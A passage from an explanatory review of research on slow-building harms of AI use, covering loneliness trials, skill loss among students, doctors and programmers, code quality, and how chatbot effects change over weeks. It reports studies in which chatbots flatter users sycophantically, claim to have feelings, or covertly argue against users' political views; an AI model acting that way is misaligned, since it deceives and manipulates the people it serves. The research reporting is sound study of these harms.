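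Participants also did not have to follow their instructions. They privately recorded the days on which they talked to an AI system about personal matters and reported the total at the end. The researchers never saw the conversations. Fréget and colleagues report that the assignment substantially increased social and emotional use of AI. Their planned main analysis compares participants by assigned group, whether or not they complied. This keeps the groups comparable but dilutes the measured effect. If the assignment made only half the group talk to a chatbot daily, and each of those people became lonelier by 0.10 SD, the group's average loneliness would rise by only 0.05 SD. According to the trial's registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), people in the control group continued their usual AI use, so some of them were having personal conversations too.

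The main weakness is that the treatment group received both a chatbot and a daily instruction to discuss their experiences, feelings, goals and concerns, while the control group received neither. If people become gloomier when they examine their worries every day, a paper diary might have done the same harm. A third group that wrote about the same subjects without AI would have separated the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the instruction. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that AI conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. This is plausible, but the researchers could not check it because they did not see the conversations.

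### Following users for a year

All these trials lasted four weeks or less, and the researchers decided when people would chat. In a panel study, researchers survey the same people several times without assigning them to anything. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) reported a 12-month panel study of more than 2,000 adults, half from the United Kingdom and the rest from the United States, Canada and Australia. Participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially over the past four months, for example for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

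Folk and Dunn examined whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness, loneliness predicts later chatbot use, or both, and got different answers from two measures. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

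Folk and Dunn describe the broader measure as more stable, which may explain why the two measures gave different results. If people's scores barely move between surveys, there is little change for chatbot use to predict, and a study could miss a small but real harm. Answers to a single question can shift more easily, but some of the shifts will reflect a bad week or a careless answer. Both the null result on the broader measure and the positive result on the single question are therefore weak evidence about whether chatbots do harm. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

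Many participants also missed surveys. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people completed at least one of the four surveys, but only 979 completed all four and 466 completed three. The other 704 completed one or two, and a single response can't show change over time.

The study's strength is that people used chatbots for their own reasons and for much longer than in any of the trials. Because Folk and Dunn questioned the same people repeatedly, they could examine which change came first. But knowing the order does not remove confounding, because one event can cause both changes at different times. Someone whose marriage begins to fail in spring may turn to a chatbot at once and feel most isolated in autumn, after their partner has moved out.

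### Paying users to stop

In a deactivation experiment, researchers randomly assign some existing users to stop using a product for a time. Social scientists had used this design to study Facebook. Zhao, Wang and colleagues applied it to AI assistants between May and July 2026 in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026).

The researchers recruited 625 ChatGPT users in the United States who used it for at least 15 minutes a day, had done so for at least a month, and would accept $40 a week to give up AI. They assigned 306 people to stop for 14 days and 319, the control group, to stop for one day. They gave the control group a short break instead of none so that participants would be less likely to guess the hoped-for result, and to keep dropout similar in the two groups. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT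 accounts for messages sent from other devices.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the control group. On the eight-question scale that Fang and colleagues used, this small effect would be like about six in ten people changing one answer by one step. The two-week group also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact.

These participants had not mainly used AI for company. About 84 per cent said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small requests for help that would otherwise bring people together. Some participants in the two-week group described asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues. But only 7.7 per cent of the written answers explicitly mentioned turning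 to people in place of AI, and 42 per cent reported little or no change in social life.

The two-week break from AI did not significantly change people's emotional state or general psychological well-being. This limits what the experiment can show about harm, because a slightly lonelier person is not necessarily less happy. It also makes it less likely that participants, who knew whether they had given up AI, reported improvements to please the researchers. If they had, they would probably have reported better moods as well.

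### How firm is the deactivation result?

The most serious problem is that more people dropped out of the control group, where 74 per cent completed the final survey, compared with 86 per cent of the two-week group. Money may be one reason, since participants earned $80 for completing the long break and less than $6 for the short one. The study would overstate the benefit of stopping if the control participants who dropped out were mostly people with full social lives, and understate it if they were mostly the loneliest. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they weighted the data to account for dropout, but weighting can correct only for differences that the researchers measured.

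Two weeks after the experiment, with everyone free to use AI again, the two-week group was less lonely than the control group by 0.16 SD. This is larger than the earlier estimate of 0.10 SD, but the true benefit might have grown, stayed the same or shrunk. The published p-values imply that the true effect could plausibly be from 0.01 to 0.19 SD for the first estimate and from 0.03 to 0.30 SD for the second. The follow-up also included only 442 of the original 625 people, and the researchers used a different statistical model for it.

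It is also unclear why the benefit lasted. At follow-up, people in the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group did. But ChatGPT usage data shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference between the groups. Some people may have overstated how much they had cut down, which is a reason for caution about their other answers too.

Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the size of the one they found. They had registered an analysis comparing only the first and last surveys, but instead used all the surveys. They report that the two approaches gave similar estimates. Even so, the main result was only just statistically significant, and another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact size of the effect.

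The result applies less widely because the experiment excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week. That probably ruled out people who depend on AI for their jobs and those most attached to it. If attached users suffer the most harm, the experiment underestimated the average effect, but it may have overestimated the effect if those users gain the most from AI.

### What withdrawal can reveal about slow harm

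Deactivation experiments are especially useful for studying slow-onset harm because participants have already used AI for months or years, so researchers do not have to wait for exposure to build up. The design will become more useful as AI spreads, because it will be harder to find people who have never used AI and can be assigned to start.

Zhao and colleagues found that people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer benefited more from stopping, but the time people spent on AI each day made no difference. This is what one would expect if the harm builds up as people reorganise their lives around AI over many months. But people chose when to open their accounts, and early adopters may differ in age, job or personality, any of which could affect how they respond to a break. The finding is a good reason to test for slow-onset harm, but it does not establish that such harm occurs.

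The design can detect only harm that begins to reverse during the break. At Woburn, soil on the ammonium plots kept growing more acidic for decades after the fertiliser stopped, so a two-year break would have wrongly suggested that the fertiliser had no effect. Similarly, a user who has let friendships lapse may need far longer than two weeks to rebuild them, so a null result from a short break would not show that years of use had been harmless.

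Stopping can also affect people in its own right, because they may feel frustrated without a tool they rely on or enjoy the novelty of a break. A short break also doesn't recreate life without AI, since the participant's friends and colleagues keep using it. If those colleagues have stopped asking each other questions, they won't start again because one person gives up ChatGPT for two weeks.

### Why the results can all be right

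The three designs measure different things. Trials that assign people to use a chatbot measure what happens when they start chatting on a researcher's schedule. Panel studies measure how loneliness changes as people use chatbots by choice. Deactivation experiments measure what happens when regular users stop.

Studies of chatbot use and loneliness can report different results and still all be accurate, without contradicting one another. Suppose an office worker starts using a chatbot in January. For the first month she still takes most of her questions to colleagues, so a four-week trial finds no effect. By December she asks the chatbot first and has lost several short conversations a week. If researchers then pay her to stop, she goes back to her colleagues and feels a little less lonely. A second person starts confiding in a chatbot because his marriage is ending. A panel study records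 that his use rises and then his loneliness does, although the chatbot may have had no part in it. A third person agrees to discuss his troubles with an AI system every day for a French research team, and broods on them more than he would have otherwise.

The studies also differ in how participants used chatbots. The French participants talked about their feelings, Guingrich and Graziano's talked to a companion app, and most of Zhao's wanted help with tasks. Evidence that personal conversations cause harm would not show that asking for recipes does, because recipe requests would have to cause harm in some other way, such as by replacing a phone call to a relative.

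Sample size also explains some of the apparent conflict. If regular use raises loneliness by 0.1 SD, Guingrich and Graziano would probably have missed the effect in 183 people, and so would Li when comparing the chatbot with the diary. The French trial would almost certainly have found it. The null results are therefore compatible with the French result, but they are equally compatible with ordinary use having no effect, if the harm in France came from the daily instruction to discuss personal matters.

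On balance, the experiments suggest that chatbot use is more likely to increase loneliness slightly than to reduce it lastingly, at least among adults who are not severely lonely to begin with. The evidence on whether the effect grows with time is much weaker. None of these experiments assigned people to use or avoid AI for more than four weeks. The French researchers measured loneliness only at the start and the end, so they could not tell whether the gap was still widening. The best hints of slow onset are the stronger effect in Zhao's longer-term users and Folk and Dunn's result with a single question, but neither result comes from assigning people to different lengths of use.

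| Study | People | Length | What it compares | Measure of loneliness | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Nine kinds of assigned ChatGPT use | 8 questions | No significant effect of condition in the revised paper; heavier users fared worse |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Assigned companion chatbot or word games | 20 questions | No significant effect |
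| Li | 296 students | 2 weeks | Assigned chatbot, human peer or diary | Questionnaire at start and end | Lower only with a human peer; chatbot no better than diary |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Chatbot users in several experiments | Up to 1 week | Feelings around each conversation | Ratings soon after chatting | Lower straight after a chat |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Assigned personal AI conversations or usual behaviour | 3 questions, plus a single rating | Higher with AI conversations |
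| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 | 12 months | Changes in chosen use and in loneliness | Single question; broader scale of connection | Use predicts loneliness on the single question only; low connection predicts use on the broader scale |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625, with 442 at follow-up | 2 weeks, plus follow-up 2 weeks later | Existing users who stop for 14 days or 1 day | Loneliness questionnaire | Lower by 0.10 SD after stopping, and by 0.16 SD at follow-up |

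## Can skills and code get worse while output holds up?

Someone who loses a skill while AI does the work may not find out until they have to work alone, whereas people can usually tell when they feel lonely. Suppose an accountant spots 80 per cent of faulty invoices by herself and 95 per cent with an AI system. Two years later she might spot only 60 per cent by herself but still 95 per cent with the system. An employer who looks only at the finished work would see no change, in the same way that good harvests at Rothamsted hid the fact that the chalk was running out.

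The remedy is an unassisted test, which measures what people can do without AI after a period of working with it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that AI companies have most of the data but lack such tests. Their records of millions of conversations show how people use AI, but not whether they become more capable without it. Experiments that test unaided ability have involved about a thousand people at most, and often far fewer.

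### Failing to learn a skill and losing one

In a hypothetical course, trainees score 40 out of 100 at the start. Those who study without AI reach 70, and those who study with it reach 55. A before-and-after test of the AI users would show only their 15-point gain. Comparing them with the control group is the only way to see that they missed out on another 15 points.

An experienced worker whose unaided score drops from 80 to 70 has lost some skill. To establish this, researchers need a starting score and a control group.

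The two harms also differ in timing. Testing trainees can reveal a failure to learn within an hour. Experts already have skill to draw on, so a loss may take months or years to appear. This is probably why researchers know much more about learners than about experts.

### Trials with learners

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils in maths classes at a Turkish high school. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints without revealing the answer. A control group practised without AI. All of them then took an exam without AI.

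According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the control group but scored 17 per cent lower on the exam. Pupils with the tutor solved 127 per cent more practice problems and scored about the same as the control group on the exam. A school that looked only at practice scores would have wrongly concluded that both versions helped pupils learn. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* also reports a mismatch between how much pupils thought they had learned and how they performed.

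*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that the same thing happened with logic puzzles, where people scored higher while using AI than they did afterwards on their own.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 working programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of 0.74 SD. Shen and Tamkin call this 17 per cent, although it is closer to 15 per cent of the available points. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

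Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The seven participants who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, while the four who had it write all their code averaged 39 per cent. But these groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the seven may have been keener to learn.

### How long the learning gap lasts

Anthropic acknowledges that a quiz taken minutes after the task may not predict long-term skill. Two other studies tested people later. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students took a quiz straight after a programming task. The 26 who had worked without AI scored 53 per cent, and the 29 who had used it scored 41 per cent. The gap was the same 48 hours later, so the AI users had learned less to begin with but did not forget faster. Fan also cites a 2025 trial by Barcaui with 120 students, in which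 those with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

Some of what an unassisted test measures may be a reaction to losing the AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. In their first experiment, the AI group solved 57 per cent of those three problems and the control group 74 per cent. However, the researchers had excluded people who did badly on the earlier problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass that check by copying from the AI. In a second experiment, they based exclusions on an unaided test at the start, and the gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71 against 77 per cent), or 0.20 SD.

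The AI group had probably practiced less, or tried less hard once they no longer had help, since people don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. Either could do lasting damage if it happened every day, but the experiment was too short to tell.

### Trials in which AI did no harm

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result. They asked undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without ordinary AI tools. Those with AI scored 0.27 SD higher on a test taken without it, and the benefit lasted a week later. Fan reports that the gains were concentrated among students who asked the AI to explain concepts. Students who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

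Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield, in *Allowing Generative AI in Class*, compared two sections of an economics course over a semester. One section could use AI, with training, and the other could not. They found no detectable difference in supervised exam scores, but with 29 students in one section and 28 in the other, they would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.5 standard deviations.

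These results could all be explained by people letting AI do the thinking that would have taught them the skill. Bastani's trial is the best evidence for this because the researchers assigned pupils to get either answers or hints, while users in the other studies made that choice themselves. A single verdict on whether AI harms learning would therefore be misleading, and evaluators should test each design separately.

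### What happens in schools over several years

The trials above measured the effects of a few hours or weeks of use. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. It compared the change in each pupil's marks after starting to use AI with the change over the same period among pupils who had not started. Homework scores rose by 18 per cent, while scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 per cent within six months. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18 and 24 per cent, but the full drop took about two years to appear.

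This is the clearest sign so far of a slow-onset harm to learning. The delay may be because an entrance exam covers several years of lessons, so a pupil who started using AI a few months beforehand would already have learned most of the material. A six-month study would have found harm but underestimated its eventual effect on the exams that matter most to pupils.

The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* explains why schools were slow to react. Most teachers saw a pupil in only one subject, where a 20 per cent drop is not unusual. It took until June 2025 for the county's average marks to fall by about 10 per cent, because few pupils had used AI for long enough before then.

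However, the pupils chose when to start using AI and reported the date themselves. A pupil who lost interest in school might have turned to AI and stopped studying at the same time. Two findings support the researchers' explanation, but a loss of interest could also produce both. The heaviest users lost most, about 30 per cent compared with 5 per cent for those who used AI for an hour a week or less, and pupils who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users did just as well in exams.

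*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, rather than pupils' reports. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems.

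ALEKS also runs a college placement test in which one question in 30 is randomly assigned to check what students remember. Under supervision, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. If students had previously got 70 per cent right, they would now get about 64 per cent. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85 per cent. A change in teaching or in the student population probably would not push the two results in opposite directions, so AI is the most likely explanation. The size of the loss is much less certain, because the supervised result rests on only 6,698 answers and is compatible with a fall in the odds of 2 to 44 per cent.

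### Do experienced doctors lose skills?

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths called polyps in the bowel. Some polyps, known as adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected polyps on the screen during the examination.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. That is a drop of six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

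The review's main objection is that the study had no randomised comparison. Detection might have fallen because of the season, a wider trend or a change in the patients. For example, once the centres had AI, doctors might have used it for the patients most likely to have polyps and examined lower-risk patients without it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI would have shown whether detection was falling anyway.

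In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
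|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent, a rise to about 31 per cent, or anything in between, so they don't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, which suggests they never relied on it much.

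Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A loss that reverses soon after people stop using AI would show up in the Polish study but could be missed in the Norwegian one. The less experienced Norwegians had well over a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some harm.

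Learning with AI may even help beginners in this field. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees taught with AI detection later did better in their own colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. Experienced doctors may plausibly lose some of their skill, but nobody has yet established this.

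### Code as the hidden stock

In software, harm can build up in the code itself. Users can see whether a program works, but not whether its code has become so tangled that the next change will take twice as long. Programmers call this problem technical debt.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that can change many files at once. The researchers searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for the settings files that Cursor users add to a project. They matched the 806 projects they found with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor, then compared monthly changes in the two groups until August 2025.

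In the first month after adopting Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared after two months, but two measures of quality stayed worse. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by 30 per cent, and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 42 per cent.

Most of this increase came from the projects having more code. When He and colleagues accounted for size, the rise in warnings disappeared and complexity was only about 9 per cent higher. People still have to maintain the extra code, but the 42 per cent figure does not mean each line written with Cursor was that much worse.

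Technical debt explains only part of why the speed gain faded. The researchers estimate that code complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain. They suspect that many programmers tried Cursor, became frustrated and used it less. A Cursor settings file shows that someone tried the tool, but not that anyone kept using it. Projects also chose whether to adopt Cursor, and some in the comparison group may have used other AI tools.

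*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether AI-assisted code is harder to maintain. Programmers first added a feature to a web application, with or without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each programmer's code to a new programmer, who developed it further without AI. The 151 participants were nearly all professionals. The new programmers took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the original programmer had used AI.

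Both results can be right. Borg and colleagues studied a single addition to a single program, so they could not have seen a burden that builds up as a project grows over months. The study by He and colleagues found that buildup, but it measured the code's complexity with a scoring program and did not observe people working with it. A better study would repeat Borg's second stage on the same projects every few months. It would also need newer tools, because Borg's experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common.

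### When the loss matters

If AI is always available, some skills may not be worth keeping. Goedecke argues in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that companies pay software engineers to deliver working software, so an engineer who avoids a tool that makes them much faster is worse at the job. He adds that people who learn less from each task may still learn more overall, since someone who learns 75 per cent as much per task but completes twice as many tasks learns 1.5 times as much. He notes that about half of the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's trial spent most of their time retyping the AI's code, and that the rest were 25 per cent faster than the control group.

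Goedecke isn't sure that the extra volume makes up for the lost depth, and the volume would not help with every skill. Someone who hands all the debugging to an AI gets little practice at it, however many programs they finish.

Lost skill matters most when the AI is absent or wrong. If the decline was real, the Polish patients whose doctors examined them without AI would have been worse off. If a hospital used AI for every patient, a doctor who had become worse at finding polyps unaided would do harm only when the system failed or missed a polyp that the doctor would once have caught. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the gap between the groups was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill programmers need to check an AI's work. As AI systems make fewer mistakes, programmers will need that skill less often, but they will also get less practice at it.

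Beginners have more at stake, because they need early skills in order to learn later ones. An experienced programmer who forgets the details of a library can look them up, but a trainee who never learned how programs fail may not know what to look for.

### A schedule for testing without AI

Suppose a software company with 600 programmers, 120 of them in their first two years of work, is introducing an AI coding assistant. It picks half of its teams at random to start using it now, and the rest start a year later. Everyone takes a one-hour test without AI before the first teams start. After that, the company tests everyone once a year and a small random sample in between.

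| Month | Who takes the test | What the results can show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All 600 | Starting scores |
| 3, 6 and 9 | 60 newcomers and 60 experienced programmers | Large early losses, and roughly when they begin |
| 12 | All 600, before the remaining teams start | The effect of a year's use |
| 15, 18 and 21 | 60 newcomers and 60 experienced programmers | Large later losses |
| 24 | All 600 | Two years' use compared with one |

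Newcomers make up half of each sample, though only a fifth of the staff, because the evidence of harm is strongest for learners. The company does not test everyone every quarter, because frequent tests would give people the practice that the assistant may be taking away. The study lasts two years because the full drop in entrance-exam scores took that long to appear in the Chinese data. If the early teams do worse than the late ones at month 24, the harm is probably still growing in the second year.

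At month 12 the company can compare 300 users with 300 people still waiting, enough to reliably detect a gap of about 0.23 SD. Among newcomers, with about 60 in each group, the smallest gap it can reliably detect is about 0.5 SD. The newcomer comparison would detect a gap as large as Shen and Tamkin's but could easily miss one half that size. In practice both comparisons will be somewhat less sensitive, because people on the same team tend to resemble each other.

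Each test has three tasks: finding a planted fault in code that an AI wrote, adding a feature to an unfamiliar program, and explaining how part of the company's own system works. The first tests the skill needed to supervise AI. The second tests whether people can apply what they know to a new problem. Fan recommends testing this along with what people remember after a delay. The company should prepare several versions of the test, equal in difficulty, so that nobody sees the same tasks twice.

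The company should also test the code twice a year. Programmers make a standard change, without AI, to code written by another team, and the company compares how long the change takes in code from teams with and without the assistant. This repeats Borg's second stage as the code grows.

Someone has to supervise the tests. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent did so in the next pilot despite stricter warnings. This stopped only when the researchers switched to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. The company should also keep individual scores out of decisions about pay and promotion, partly because staff would otherwise have a reason to cheat.

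The programme takes 2,520 hours of testing over two years, about 0.1 per cent of the programmers' working time, plus time to write and mark the tests and check the code. The company should decide before the programme starts what result would make it act. For instance, if users fall more than 0.25 SD behind in finding faults by month 12, it could have a randomly chosen half of the teams work without AI for a few hours a week, then check at month 24 whether those teams have recovered more than the others.

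## Do small effects add up, and how long must a study run to see them?

The software company in the last example tests its programmers every few months because nobody knows in advance how an effect of AI will develop. It may grow with use, as acidity did at Woburn. It may level off once people have adjusted, or fade as the novelty wears off. It may also be delayed, staying near zero until a buffer runs out. A study that measures people only once, after four weeks, cannot distinguish a growing effect from a fading one and will miss a delayed one.

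Few trials have measured AI users often enough to show how an effect changes over time. In those that did, some effects grew, but others levelled off or faded, sometimes in the same people.

### What changed over weeks of regular conversation

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made five versions of one language model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and behaved as if they wanted a relationship with the user. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, randomly assigned each to one version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned the topic, either personal and emotional matters or government policy. Participants rated the chatbot after every conversation and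 answered questions about attachment every Friday, mostly on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Groups compared | Gap at first (points) | Gap at the end (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | Warm and cold versions | 11 | 4 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | Emotional and political subjects | 7 | 10 |
| Comfort in sharing personal things | Emotional and political subjects | 4 | 9 |
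| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | Warm and cold versions | 14 on average over the month | No significant change from week to week |

The warm versions lost most of their early advantage because people tired of them and gradually found the cold versions more engaging. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies typically train models on people's ratings of single conversations, and so may be selecting a style whose appeal soon wears off. Talking about emotional subjects rather than policy made the first conversation 2.6 points more engaging, but this advantage shrank by 0.22 points a session and was gone after about twelve sessions.

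Reliance and self-disclosure grew during the four-week trial, but they can't keep growing at the same pace, and the trial was too short to show when they would slow down. The gap in comfort with sharing personal things widened by about 1.7 points a week. At that rate it would pass 90 points within a year, but participants already averaged 68 on a scale that stops at 100.

Each Friday, participants also rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Sadness rose in every group, slightly faster with the warmer versions, but most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. They may have become attached over the month, or they may have been reacting to the end of the study. A straight line fitted to the four weekly averages would slope upwards in either case, so the slope doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

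The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, with a plausible range of −0.05 to 0.05 SD. People who discussed emotional topics for a month ended it with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed policy. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the topic made no difference a month later. The effect may require repeated conversations, or the effect of a single conversation may have faded by then. The difference may also have arisen because discussing policy helped, not because discussing emotions did harm. Compared with the people who had one conversation, those who discussed policy for a month felt better and those who discussed emotions felt about the same, although the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random.

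In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm whatever the user thinks. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. Participants with the sycophantic or neutral chatbot felt better understood by it as the weeks passed, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the change was probably in the participants.

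Other effects came early and held steady over the three weeks. Most people preferred asking friends and family for advice to asking a chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70, although it spent as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs to be confirmed in another trial. People who enjoy their friends' company less may eventually see less of them, but three weeks is too short to find out. The researchers leave open whether the effects would intensify or level off over months or years.

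### Does weak pressure add up to strong persuasion?

Among other worries, Mitchell and colleagues list persuasion spread over many sessions, with too little pressure in any one session to notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three conditions for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

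Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the covert effect had kept growing at the same pace, it would have taken about 85 weeks to match the open conversation. The researchers conclude that experiments that assign people to persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into such a conversation.

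This is good evidence against the idea that slight pressure quickly compounds into a large change of mind. It is weaker evidence about years of use, and about subjects that come up more often than an economic policy. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night about whether their partner can be trusted is exposed to much more of this pressure.

A large immediate effect may also fade, so researchers need to measure it again later. According to *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, personalised conversations with an AI system made people less confident in their political beliefs, and the effect lasted for up to 21 days.

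### Reading an onset time off a graph

Researchers can also see a delay where there may be none. In the APPROVe trial, researchers gave 2,586 patients either Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) or a placebo for up to three years to find out whether the drug prevented bowel polyps. Bresalier, Sandler, Quan and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, reported 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events in the drug group and 26 in the placebo group. They wrote that the extra risk "became apparent" only after 18 months.

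Merck had withdrawn Vioxx in 2004 and faced thousands of lawsuits. The company argued in court that short-term use had been safe, and the 18-month statement strengthened its case (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction*, 2006).

In June 2006 the journal corrected the paper. The blog post *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (2006) reproduces the correction's wording. The researchers had planned to use the logarithm of time when testing whether the ratio between the two groups' risks changed over time, but they had used time itself. With the planned method, the evidence for a change was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07). The only remaining evidence for a delay was that two lines on a graph seemed to separate at 18 months, and the journal deleted the statements about a delay.

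Such lines tend to separate late even when the risk is higher from the first day, because each shows the total number of events so far and both start at zero. If the events in APPROVe had come at an even rate, there would have been about eight in the drug group and four in the placebo group after six months. That difference is hard to see on a graph and could easily be chance. After 18 months there would have been 23 and 13, and a real difference of that size would reach statistical significance only about four times in ten.

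The graph also depended on which events were counted. The news service HealthDay reported that the original analysis had left out events more than two weeks after a patient stopped taking the drug. With those events included, the groups began to diverge at about four months, though the numbers were too small to be significant.

The corrected data could not establish that the risk was elevated the whole time people were on the drug, although some reports, including CBS News' *Revised Study Reveals Vioxx Flaw*, said it was. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), counted 59 events against 34 and found that the ratio between the groups did not change substantially over time. It describes the data as compatible with an early increase in risk. Its lead researcher, John Baron, cautioned that the numbers were too small for detailed conclusions about when the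 risk began and ended, according to MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity*. A pooled analysis of other rofecoxib trials also points towards an early start. The trials lasted from four weeks to over a year, and the relative risk of a heart attack did not vary significantly with their length, according to AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*.

A researcher who wants to claim that a harm from AI begins only after a certain time should compare the early and late effects directly, using a test chosen in advance. Finding a statistically significant effect late but not early is not enough. This mistake can hurt people, because a company could use a supposed safe period to reassure new users.

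### How many people a trial needs

Two groups of people will differ slightly by chance even if AI has no effect on them. The more people there are in each group, the smaller this chance difference tends to be. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

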